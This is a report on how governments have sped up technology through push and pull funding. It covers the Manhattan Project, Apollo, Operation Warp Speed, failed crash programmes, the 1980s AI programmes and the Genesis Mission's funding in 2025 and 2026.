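President Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942, partly because of a mistaken fear that Germany might soon have one. According to the Nuclear Museum, researchers at Columbia University were then trying to separate uranium-235 with centrifuges and by pumping uranium gas through a very fine barrier (gaseous diffusion). A Berkeley team was trying to separate it with magnets, and a Chicago team was trying to make plutonium, an alternative bomb material, in a reactor.

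None of the enrichment methods was clearly best. *More Uranium Research*, a history of the project, explains that the centrifuge method might have needed tens of thousands of machines, and that the barrier for gaseous diffusion, which had to withstand corrosive gas, was even harder to make. The Army dropped centrifuges after a pilot plant but built several other methods at full size. It ran three enrichment methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. It also began building the huge plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, only six months after breaking ground on the pilot plant that was supposed to show how to run the larger one.

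The government reimbursed companies' costs because nobody could quote a price for a kind of factory that had never been built. DuPont, which built Hanford, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. A prize was hardly possible, because announcing one would have revealed the project and the government would have been the only customer for a bomb.

The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It took longer than that and cost nearly fifteen times as much. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. Few peacetime programmes could have gone so far over budget without strong opposition.

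### What parallel paths buy

Suppose a government has three independent ways to make a material. Each takes two years to try, costs $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of working. If the government tries all three at once, the chance that they all fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the chance that at least one works within two years is 87.5 per cent. Trying them one after another gives the same overall chance, but may take six years.

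| | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within two years | 50% | 87.5% |
| Chance of success within four years | 75% | 87.5% |
| Chance of success within six years | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average time until the government succeeds or runs out of options | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Average cost | $175 million | $300 million |

A government that tries one path at a time can stop at the first success, so it spends less on average. Trying all three at once costs an extra $125 million and saves 18 months. Saving that time may not be worth the money when the goal is a better battery, but it may easily be worth it to a country at war. Each further path adds less to the chance of success. A fourth would cost another $100 million and raise that chance only to about 94 per cent.

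The calculation also assumes that the routes do not share a weakness. Every route to bomb material was useful only if a fast chain reaction would produce an explosion. If there had been a one in five chance that it would not, three such routes would have had a 70 per cent chance of producing a bomb instead of 87.5 per cent. Adding more routes could never have raised the chance above 80 per cent.

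In other ways the calculation undervalues parallel work. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of how managers use the method, notes that working in parallel also gives them better information for choosing between approaches. At Oak Ridge, the enrichment methods turned out to be more useful together. None of the plants was producing highly enriched uranium fast enough, so engineers fed partly enriched material from one into the next.

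The project also changed course when its plans failed. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type bomb they had designed, so they switched to a design that used explosives to crush the metal. Lenfle, in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, treats parallel work and trial and error as the two ways to manage a project whose problems nobody can foresee. Another paper he co-wrote, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020), finds that the Manhattan Project used both. It adds that experienced project managers dislike hearing this, because they were trained to finish and approve each phase before starting the next.

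There is good evidence that the money sped up the development of the bomb. German scientists also knew about fission, but according to Gosling, Germany was not much closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Britain made important theoretical advances but could not afford a full programme of its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but its spies had supplied American designs, so that date does not show how long the work would have taken without the Manhattan Project.

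### A deadline for the Moon

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. The United States had launched its first astronaut 20 days earlier, on a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. *Moonshot*, a working paper on the programme's economic effects (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), shows that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending. About half went to Apollo.

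NASA bought most of the work from companies. Its own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, opposed a larger government payroll and wanted the money to strengthen the aerospace industry. The large contracts generally reimbursed costs and added a fee. In the mid-1960s NASA began to tie part of the fee to cost, schedule and performance, which added a small element of pull. Its orders for finished equipment also created demand for new components, including integrated circuits.

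Apollo used parallel paths less than the Manhattan Project did. NASA used paper studies to compare three ways to reach the Moon, and in 1962 chose to send a small landing craft down from lunar orbit. NASA saved time mainly by combining tests. The first Saturn V rocket flew in 1967 with every stage working, whereas engineers would normally have tested the stages one by one in separate flights.

The hurry may also have made the programme more dangerous. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and investigators found many faults in the capsule's design and workmanship. NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no crew for 20 months, but still landed Apollo 11 on the Moon in July 1969.

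The Moon landing is the clearest case of acceleration, in this report's sense of an earlier start, because no company had a reason to attempt it. But the capability did not last, and nobody has landed there since the final crew left in December 1972. By 1988 NASA and its contractors employed about 52,000 people, an eighth of the number in 1965.

### Did Apollo make the economy more productive?

Supporters of large research programmes often say that Apollo repaid its cost through new technology for other industries. As with other research funding, this is hard to test because the firms NASA chose might have grown quickly without its money.

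In the published version of *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) dealt with this problem by using declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies needed for spaceflight, so that the list would not reflect NASA's choice of contractors. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find out which industries in which counties had the relevant skills before the space race.

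Kantor and Whalley compared industries capable of space work with other industries in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. For example, they would count a county's electronics industry as capable if its firms had patented devices in 1955 similar to guidance systems that the CIA reported the Soviets were developing, whether or not NASA later hired any of those firms. The two groups had followed similar trends before the space race, which makes it more likely that NASA's money caused the later difference.

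Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment, capital and output in space-related industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to other industries. But firms grew without becoming more productive, and the benefits did not reach other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. Each dollar NASA spent raised output by about 30 cents. General government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University, where Kantor works.

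The size of the effect is less certain than the lack of spillovers. The 2023 working paper by Kantor and Whalley put the gain at $1.60 per dollar, more than five times the published figure, although it too found no local productivity gains. Both versions cover only manufacturing and leave out NASA's own laboratories, its grants to universities and any benefits abroad, so they could miss some spillovers.

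The result looks very different from Gross and Sampat's finding that wartime research contracts led to decades of extra patenting. One possible reason is that the wartime contracts paid for more new science. Kantor thinks Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. Whalley concludes that governments should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission, which for Apollo was landing on the Moon.

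### Moderna and Pfizer

The government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The program looked for vaccines that could enter large trials between July and November and whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. It chose six, using three different technologies, so that a problem with one technology would not stop all of them. Two of the three technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine, according to GAO. One of those two was messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to attack.

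The first two vaccines to succeed both used mRNA, but the government paid for them differently. The table shows their funding as of late December 2020. It is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020) and, for the Pfizer order, Lauerman's *U.S. government secures 100 million doses of Pfizer, BioNTech vaccine* (2020).

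| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | $955 million | None |
| Purchase order | $3.1 billion for 200 million doses | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses |
| Price per dose | $15.50 | $19.50 |
| Price per dose, including development money | About $20 | $19.50 |
| Protection in trials | 94.5% | 95% |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |

Moderna had never brought a product to market, and the government helped pay for its trials. Pfizer had annual sales of more than $50 billion and could finance its own. The government would pay Pfizer only when it delivered doses of an authorised vaccine, so Pfizer bore the loss if the vaccine failed. This fits the earlier rule that push funding is most useful to firms that are short of money. Pfizer also charged more per dose, as one would expect since it took more of the risk. But including development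 money, the government paid about the same per dose for both vaccines.

The two companies differ in too many ways to serve as an experiment comparing push and pull funding. Pfizer's larger staff and greater experience could easily explain why it finished a week earlier. Pfizer received its order only five days before its final trial began, so the order cannot have prompted the early research, although Pfizer could already expect governments to buy a successful vaccine. Its partner BioNTech also had a German government grant of up to €375 million, so the partnership did not rely only on pull funding.

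Most of the American public money for the two mRNA covid-19 vaccines went on buying doses, but most of these doses were ordered after the vaccines had been shown to work, too late to speed up their invention. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) counted $31.9 billion of public spending up to March 2022, in 2022 dollars, including $29.2 billion on purchases. The spending is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim in the Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Development Innovations* that Warp Speed proves pull funding works.

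The same study found that the government had spent only $337 million on the underlying research between 1985 and 2019, but without this push funding, the purchase orders would have had much less to speed up. In 2005 scientists found out how to make mRNA that did not provoke severe inflammation, and by 2016 others had worked out the structure of the protein that a coronavirus vaccine should target. When the pandemic began, researchers could apply this knowledge to the new virus within weeks.

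Push funding also gave the government a chance to ask for something in return. Morten (2023) argues in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* that the government should have used better contracts to secure affordable access to a vaccine that public money had helped create. Tougher terms might have put off some companies or slowed negotiations, but Moderna had few other ways to raise so much money so quickly.

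### Overlapping the steps

Companies normally wait for a vaccine to pass its trials before they build large factories, because they would lose most of the money if the vaccine failed. Warp Speed paid several of them to start production during the trials. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and takes six months to prepare, and the vaccine has an even chance of failing. Starting early wastes $250 million on average but makes a successful vaccine available six months sooner. A company earns only part of the benefit of those six months, which for the country includes fewer deaths and an earlier return to work.

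By the failure test, money for these factories was push funding, even when it came in the same contract as a purchase order. Some of the vaccines the government funded failed or fell behind. It gave Merck $38 million to develop a vaccine that the company abandoned in January 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Sanofi and GSK had more than $2 billion in contracts, but their vaccine was still in early trials when Americans began receiving the first two COVID-19 vaccines.

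Vaccine makers also faced delays that money alone could not remove. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government helped speed up deliveries and foreign engineers' visas, and moved 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Some of these measures helped vaccine makers but put other buyers at a disadvantage.

Under Operation Warp Speed, the phases of vaccine trials overlapped. A small first phase checks for obvious harm, a second tests doses and immune response, and a third compares thousands of vaccinated people with others given a placebo. Companies usually finish and review each phase before paying for the next, partly to limit their losses. Under Warp Speed, they began the third while still following volunteers from the first. One company reviewed its second-phase data in three weeks instead of the usual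 six months. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on safety data from earlier vaccines based on the same technology.

All six companies still collected early safety and immune-response data from small groups before starting large trials. The regulator waited for results from the large trials, including about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose. A full licence normally requires six months of monitoring, but most side effects appear within six weeks. The companies therefore spent less time waiting but still ran the large trials.

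Speed involved some compromises. One company chose a dose that was likely to work without first finding the lowest effective one, so it may have used more vaccine than necessary. Severe allergic reactions to Pfizer's vaccine, which occurred about 11 times per million doses, became known only after the public started receiving it. But at that rate, a trial of 40,000 doses would produce an average of only 0.4 cases, so a slower trial of the same size would probably have missed them too.

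Warp Speed met its deadline for the first doses but missed its production target, with companies releasing 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. Comparing its seven months with the ten years or more that vaccines usually take exaggerates its effect, because Pfizer developed its vaccine without American development money and other countries also produced vaccines quickly. The programme probably made more difference to Moderna's progress and to the number of doses available in early 2021.

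### What the three programmes had in common

Each programme had a target that was easy to check: whether a bomb exploded, whether astronauts returned from the Moon, or whether vaccinated people in a trial fell ill less often. Managers could therefore judge very different approaches by the same result and drop those that fell behind.

The government was also the main buyer. It bought the bombs and Moon rockets for its own use and gave the vaccines away free, so sales did not depend on persuading millions of customers to pay. This assured demand made even cost-refunding contracts more attractive, because a successful contractor could expect further orders.

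War, Soviet competition and the pandemic made officials unusually willing to accept waste. They needed to be, because building parallel plants or building factories early looks like a mistake whenever one goes unused. Such spending is harder to defend when a delay doesn't obviously hurt anyone.

The programs differed more in how much of the science was known at the start. Warp Speed had a well-understood target, and Apollo mostly faced engineering problems. The Manhattan Project started with much less scientific knowledge. Chicago physicists did not achieve the first controlled chain reaction until December 1942, almost a year after Roosevelt first approved the project. But they already had a theory to guide what they tried, and they could run experiments that would quickly show if it was wrong.

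### The crash programmes that fell short

These conditions come from three successes, so they could be coincidences. Looking at programmes that failed is a better test. In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon, as Kantor and Whalley recall. Congress expanded cancer research that year, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because treatment improved, but also because smoking declined.

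The "war on cancer" had public support and a great deal of money, but cancer is many diseases, so no single test could show that researchers had defeated it. Researchers also knew too little about its causes. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a virus came from normal cells. The programme failed as a crash programme, but it paid for research that later led to treatments.

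American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had a different weakness. From 1975 to 1980 it received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the government wanted energy that was cheap, clean and secure, and private customers had to choose to buy it. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that industry considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, and the programme ended in 1986. Stopping may have been sensible, since cheaper oil had removed much of the need for the programme. Apollo did not face this risk, because a Moon landing did not have to compete in a market.

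The search for an HIV vaccine shows that a project with a clear goal, ample funding and willing buyers can still fail if the underlying science isn't ready. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing a vaccine within ten years. A trial could have tested whether it worked, and governments would have bought one that did. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that HIV vaccine research has cost $15 billion, far more than the early work on mRNA vaccines. The deadline passed without a vaccine because the virus mutates quickly and hides inside the immune system, and nobody knew how to produce lasting protection against it.

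These three failures suggest that a clear target and a willing buyer are not enough when the central scientific problem remains unsolved, though they cannot show how often crash programmes succeed. Officials may find it hard to judge at the start whether the science is far enough along. In 1942 they backed a bomb before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and it worked. In 1971 many researchers hoped that viruses caused most human cancers, which would have made vaccines possible, but most cancers turned out to have other causes.

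## What came of the government AI programmes of the 1980s?

Japan and the United States both tried to speed up the development of machine intelligence in the 1980s, mostly with push funding, and neither got the thinking machines it wanted. Like the search for an HIV vaccine, their programmes set target dates for results that depended on unsolved science. The American programme did produce faster computers, useful planning software and better speech recognition. Its contribution to the rapid progress of AI in the 2010s is less clear, because that progress came from a method the programme had mostly passed over, running on chips made for video games.

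### Japan moves first

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and understand human language. Its researchers wrote knowledge as statements in formal logic. They then designed parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once, to draw conclusions from those statements. The project cost about $400 million and produced working machines, but few outsiders used them, and ordinary commercial computers had become much faster in the meantime. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) judge that the project strengthened Japan's computer research but that the American lead in AI grew over the decade.

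The project had more effect on other governments. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which combined about £200 million of public money with £150 million from industry. In the United States, fear of losing the lead in technology to Japan coincided with President Reagan's military build-up. Salisbury (2020) explains in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that the combination made politicians unusually willing to fund DARPA's response, the Strategic Computing programme. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1 billion.

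### Three machines to drive the research

DARPA set out its plan in *Strategic Computing* (October 1983). It described a radar that was supposed to track any aircraft. Enemy pilots approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and the radar lost them all. The fix was simple, but programmers back home had to write it and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted computers that could cope with such surprises by themselves.

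Researchers were to work on several layers of technology at once. Better chips would make new kinds of parallel computer possible, and these computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and reasoning. The software would go into three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

DARPA said the applications would "pull" the technology along, meaning that a demanding application would show researchers what to work on. But DARPA paid for the attempt, so this was still push funding. The pilot's assistant came closest to pull funding. According to Roland and Shiman, Lockheed and McDonnell each paid half the cost of its own work on the assistant because it hoped this would help it win the contract for the next fighter.

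The land vehicle shows how the applications set targets for the rest of the programme. DARPA wanted it to find its own way across up to 50 km of country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. To plan its route, the vehicle would need an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. DARPA estimated that this system would need 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, compared with at most 40 million for the best conventional computers. The computers together had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

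The table compares some of the 1983 targets with the results that Roland and Shiman report.

| Area | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | Up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h on a road, and a first cross-country drive on a route it chose itself, both in 1987 |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992 | DARPA dropped the target in 1987 |
| Speech | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988 | 1,000 words at 95% accuracy in 1987, but at a tenth of the speed of speech |
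| Computing speed | 1 billion operations a second by 1986, and 1 trillion within about a decade | 2 to 10 billion a second on large problems by 1988 |

### The vehicle and the fleet

DARPA set some of these targets higher than its own experts advised. Clinton Kelly, who organised the work on the vehicle, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20 per cent. When they objected, he eased the schedule, but they still thought it was too hard.

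The work also started in the wrong order. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. The university and company researchers who would supply its vision software signed their contracts later, some not until 1986. Meanwhile, DARPA had added a public demonstration in May 1985, so Martin Marietta had to use whatever it could buy. At the demonstration, the vehicle followed a kilometre of paved road at walking pace.

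Detecting the road was far harder than anyone had expected. Low sun, shadows and dirt on the tarmac all caused the vehicle to make mistakes. One program for finding the road worked only on flat ground, and another worked on hills but not on curves. Because a demonstration was always approaching, Martin's engineers chose methods that would pass it and had little time to test the researchers' riskier ideas. DARPA judged Martin by a public test, so even with push funding the company neglected work that the test didn't reward, as competitors for a prize do.

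In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic bins in the road. A review panel met at the test site the next day, and one member complained that demonstrations were determining what the researchers worked on. DARPA abandoned the scheduled targets and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army, its intended user, had shown little interest, and one officer pointed out that such a large, slow, white vehicle would be easy to hit.

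The naval system did much better. FRESH, an expert system at Pacific Fleet headquarters, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped staff reassign them. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do tasks that had taken staff 15 hours. The Navy set the requirements, shared the cost and tested each version on live data, so the developers quickly learned what was wrong. But FRESH had an easier job, since it worked with orderly records about ships instead of pictures of a muddy road. The comparison therefore can't show how much of FRESH's success came from having a committed user.

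### New managers, less money and a different goal

The programme needed someone to make its parts fit together, but its leaders kept leaving. Three left in 1985: Robert Cooper, the head of DARPA; Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme; and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had recruited to run it. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Under one scheme, a single contractor in each branch of AI would combine everyone else's work into a complete system. The official who designed it left before DARPA formally adopted it, and his successors applied it only in part. Carnegie Mellon University, the contractor for computer vision, found it easier to write its own software than to adapt other people's.

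The programme also ran short of money. DARPA had meant to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that, but budget cuts left it with about $407 million for 1985 to 1988, a quarter less. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on parallel computers, protected the prototypes and cut nearly everything else in his budget, including software tools, by 86 per cent. Several of the military applications never received the parallel computers they were meant to use. In 1993 congressional auditors complained that the software for such machines was still too primitive to make them useful.

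Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for a large programme. He compared the effort to rowing to the Moon, which would fail however many people rowed. He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He favoured Squires's computers, which were improving quickly. Squires gave small sums to many designs and larger sums to those that still worked well when scaled up.

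DARPA moved money from weak projects to strong ones, which is sensible and which the managers of the Manhattan Project also did. But they kept the same goal, while DARPA changed its goal from machine intelligence to fast computers for scientific calculation. The original AI goals had disappeared by 1990, according to Salisbury, and the programme ended in June 1993 without any public assessment of what it had achieved.

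### What survived

Some of the software went into use. DART, a program for planning military transport, helped move American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, but give no calculation of their own. They also conclude that the work on speech and language met or exceeded its targets, and that both moved into commercial products.

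Parallel computing made the most visible progress. The best-known machine was Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, which linked about 65,000 simple processors. DARPA placed at least 16 of the second model with other organisations, and the Navy or the Pentagon's missile-defence office paid for some of these. Federal agencies or defence contractors received 90 per cent of the company's computers, according to *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994, but parallel computing continued. In 1996 Intel, whose parallel designs DARPA had also supported, built the first computer to exceed a trillion operations a second.

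DARPA estimated that by 1988 the programme had also helped 100 students earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. The programme supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs made. Carnegie Mellon kept building self-driving vehicles after DARPA cancelled Martin's, and later entered them in the robot races of 2004 to 2007.

### Wrong ideas or the wrong date?

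Schwartz's reading of this history is that money cannot speed up a field that lacks the necessary ideas. Computer vision is the best evidence for this. Researchers gained a great deal of computing power but still could not write a program that reliably interpreted camera images, whereas the same gain in power made speech recognition much better. The programme also suffered from budget cuts and frequent changes of plan, so it is not a clean test of what money can do, but steadier management would not have supplied the method that vision research lacked.

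The other view is that the money laid foundations for advances that came long after DARPA's deadlines. Issues in Science and Technology called it misleading to label the programme a failure, and pointed out that the forerunner of the internet had grown for three decades before the public noticed it. Salisbury, however, considers the advances small for $1 billion. Long delays are normal in research, as the studies of medical grants found. But people could defend any programme by appealing to future benefits, so this defence needs evidence that a later success can be traced back to the programme.

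Deep learning is the obvious success to examine. It uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of a very large number of connections, instead of following rules written by people. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a leading image-recognition contest. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards of a kind sold for playing video games. Its error rate was 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

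This supports Schwartz's view in one respect. Japan had concentrated on logic and DARPA mainly on expert systems, and both approaches assumed that people could write down what a machine needed to know. Funding more teams did little good when most of them shared that assumption. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing discounted neural networks. Schwartz did begin to fund some work on them, and one of Carnegie Mellon's later vehicles used them to drive at 62 miles an hour. But even with more funding, neural network researchers in 1985 would have lacked the millions of photographs that the internet later supplied.

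In another respect, deep learning vindicates DARPA's argument that machine vision needed far more computing power and that parallel processors were the way to get it. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would eventually need a trillion operations a second. Each of the Toronto team's graphics cards could perform about 1.5 trillion simple calculations a second and cost about $500 when it went on sale in 2010. DARPA's estimate was of the right order of magnitude for a real advance in vision, but the hardware became cheap some twenty years after DARPA needed it.

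Yet the money for that hardware came mainly from people who played games. Nvidia, which made the cards, was founded in 1993, the year Strategic Computing ended. It sold graphics chips by the million and could use the revenue to keep improving them, while Thinking Machines sold a few expensive computers, mostly to customers who depended on the government. Private buyers thus paid for improvements in parallel computing, as the military had for the integrated circuit.

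Public money still helped at other points. DARPA had paid for early research on computer graphics. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting a small group of neural network researchers when the subject was unfashionable. The group's leader, Geoffrey Hinton, was one of the three who won the 2012 contest. It is therefore easier to argue that decades of public research helped produce deep learning than that Strategic Computing did. The Canadian grants came to a tiny fraction of DARPA's billion dollars.

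## How do governments push and pull AI now, and what does their money add?

Governments still fund AI mainly through push funding, as they did in the 1980s, but companies now spend far more. Annual spending on the main public programmes is roughly 4 per cent of what three American companies planned to invest in 2026. The best-known US programme, the Genesis Mission, mostly pays scientists to use AI, and much of its money comes from existing budgets. Governments have more influence over the pace of AI through things that companies cannot easily get elsewhere, such as permission to build, advanced chips and restricted data, than through funding.

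### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department runs 17 national laboratories and several of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is building a shared platform where scientists can use these computers with AI models and government data, and use AI agents to plan and run experiments.

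Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, written for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that the order committed no money. The first awards, worth $320 million, followed in December 2025 and went largely to national laboratories.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered another $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. The department's slides describe two kinds of award. Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI improves a particular piece of research. Phase II pays a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. Officials decide after six months whether a Phase I team may compete for Phase II, though strong teams can also apply for Phase II directly.

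Both phases are push funding, though the decision at six months adds a weak element of pull, because teams with good early results can compete for at least eight times as much money. The design resembles the Energy Department's two-stage grants for small firms, where Howell found that the first award achieved far more than the second. That is a reason to watch whether the large awards justify their cost, although most Genesis teams are not small firms short of cash.

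Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the Department of Energy had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department. In July the department selected 278, about one in eighteen. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, uses AI to speed up nuclear plant construction and cut the plants' running costs.

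Twelve Phase II projects, together worth $159 million, followed in October and brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes them. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of its demonstration machine. In another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can learn from it.

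Most of these projects apply AI to another science, so they are more likely to speed up fusion or biology than AI itself. Exceptions include the national laboratories' $30 million programme to build self-improving AI models for science, and the call also invited work on AI for scientific reasoning.

### How much of the money is new?

In July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission, and the Energy Department announced over $800 million from partners. The table shows where the main sums come from. The sums overlap, so they cannot be added together.

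| Announcement | Amount | Where the money comes from | Push or pull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards, December 2025 | $320 million | A mix of new and previously planned programmes | Push |
| Call for proposals, March 2026 | $293 million | The Energy Department's budget | Push, with a review at six months |
| Federal commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Budgets of about 20 agencies | Mostly push, partly data and facilities |
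| Partner commitments, July 2026 | Over $800 million | Companies, charities and other partners | Not state funding |
| AI supercomputers and quantum work, proposed for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects | Push |

The clearest new money came from a law Congress passed in July 2025, four months before the Genesis Mission began. It gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models and scientific data, and gave the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons $115 million for AI. Some of the December awards drew on this law, but the department had opened competition for others as early as 2024. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, concludes that the department is relabelling existing money as Genesis funding instead of committing new resources.

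The $5 billion is harder to assess because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not break it down by agency or year. The total also includes datasets and research facilities, not just cash. Some agencies gave their own figures. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million for fiscal year 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027, and NASA about $100 million over a few years, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Skinner (2026) lists $583 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), including $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI. With the $250 million that the Energy Department had set aside for the July awards, these sums come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the total.

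Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). He also said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If NSF moves $100 million from ordinary chemistry grants to AI datasets for chemists, research spending does not rise, and science gains only if the datasets are worth more than the experiments they replaced.

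The partners' $800 million has a similar problem. The Department of Energy (2026) says the total includes computing credits, access to AI models and staff expertise, along with some direct funding. Google's share is $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits. Credits are useful to a laboratory that would have bought the services anyway, but they may cost Google much less than their face value, and they introduce thousands of scientists to its products.

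Some projects do attract private money. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* mentions a team that has raised more than $200 million from industry and $30 million from investors alongside its federal award. Investors might have backed such a strong team without the award, so the money doesn't prove that the award brought in extra private funding.

### Cuts to other research

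The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF by about $4.8 billion, nearly as much as all federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. The table uses figures from Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

| Agency or programme | 2026 budget | President's request for 2027 | House committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion (−55%) | $7.00 billion (−20%) |
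| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.40 billion | $7.14 billion (−15%) | $8.53 billion (+1.5%) |
| NASA science | $7.25 billion | $3.89 billion (−46%) | $6.00 billion (−17%) |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion (−54%) | $1.30 billion (−30%) |
| DARPA | $4.38 billion | $5.00 billion (+14%) | $5.10 billion (+16%) |

Congress has not accepted these cuts. It extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and in November Senate Republicans proposed modest increases for NSF and NASA science, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). Research has still suffered. Lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) reports that the government has lost many scientists.

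Even within the Energy Department, the request would cut research in most science divisions while paying for three new AI supercomputers, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. A House committee supports the mission but has asked for more detail about its costs, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026).

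The cuts matter for AI because it has often advanced through research that no company would have funded at the time. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said that NSF had supported work leading to modern AI for decades. He welcomed Genesis but did not think it could replace NSF. In the studies of medical grants, about half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the intended one. A programme built around chosen challenges may miss some of these unplanned benefits.

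### A target that is hard to check

The United States would need to raise scientific productivity by about 7 per cent a year to double it in ten years, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Gil told Congress he would judge the mission by its computing capacity, its datasets, the ability of its AI models and the number of scientists using them. These could all improve without science producing more. The mission therefore lacks the kind of target that helped Apollo, although some of its 33 challenges are more precise. One is to help electricity companies plan and run the power grid 20 to 100 times faster.

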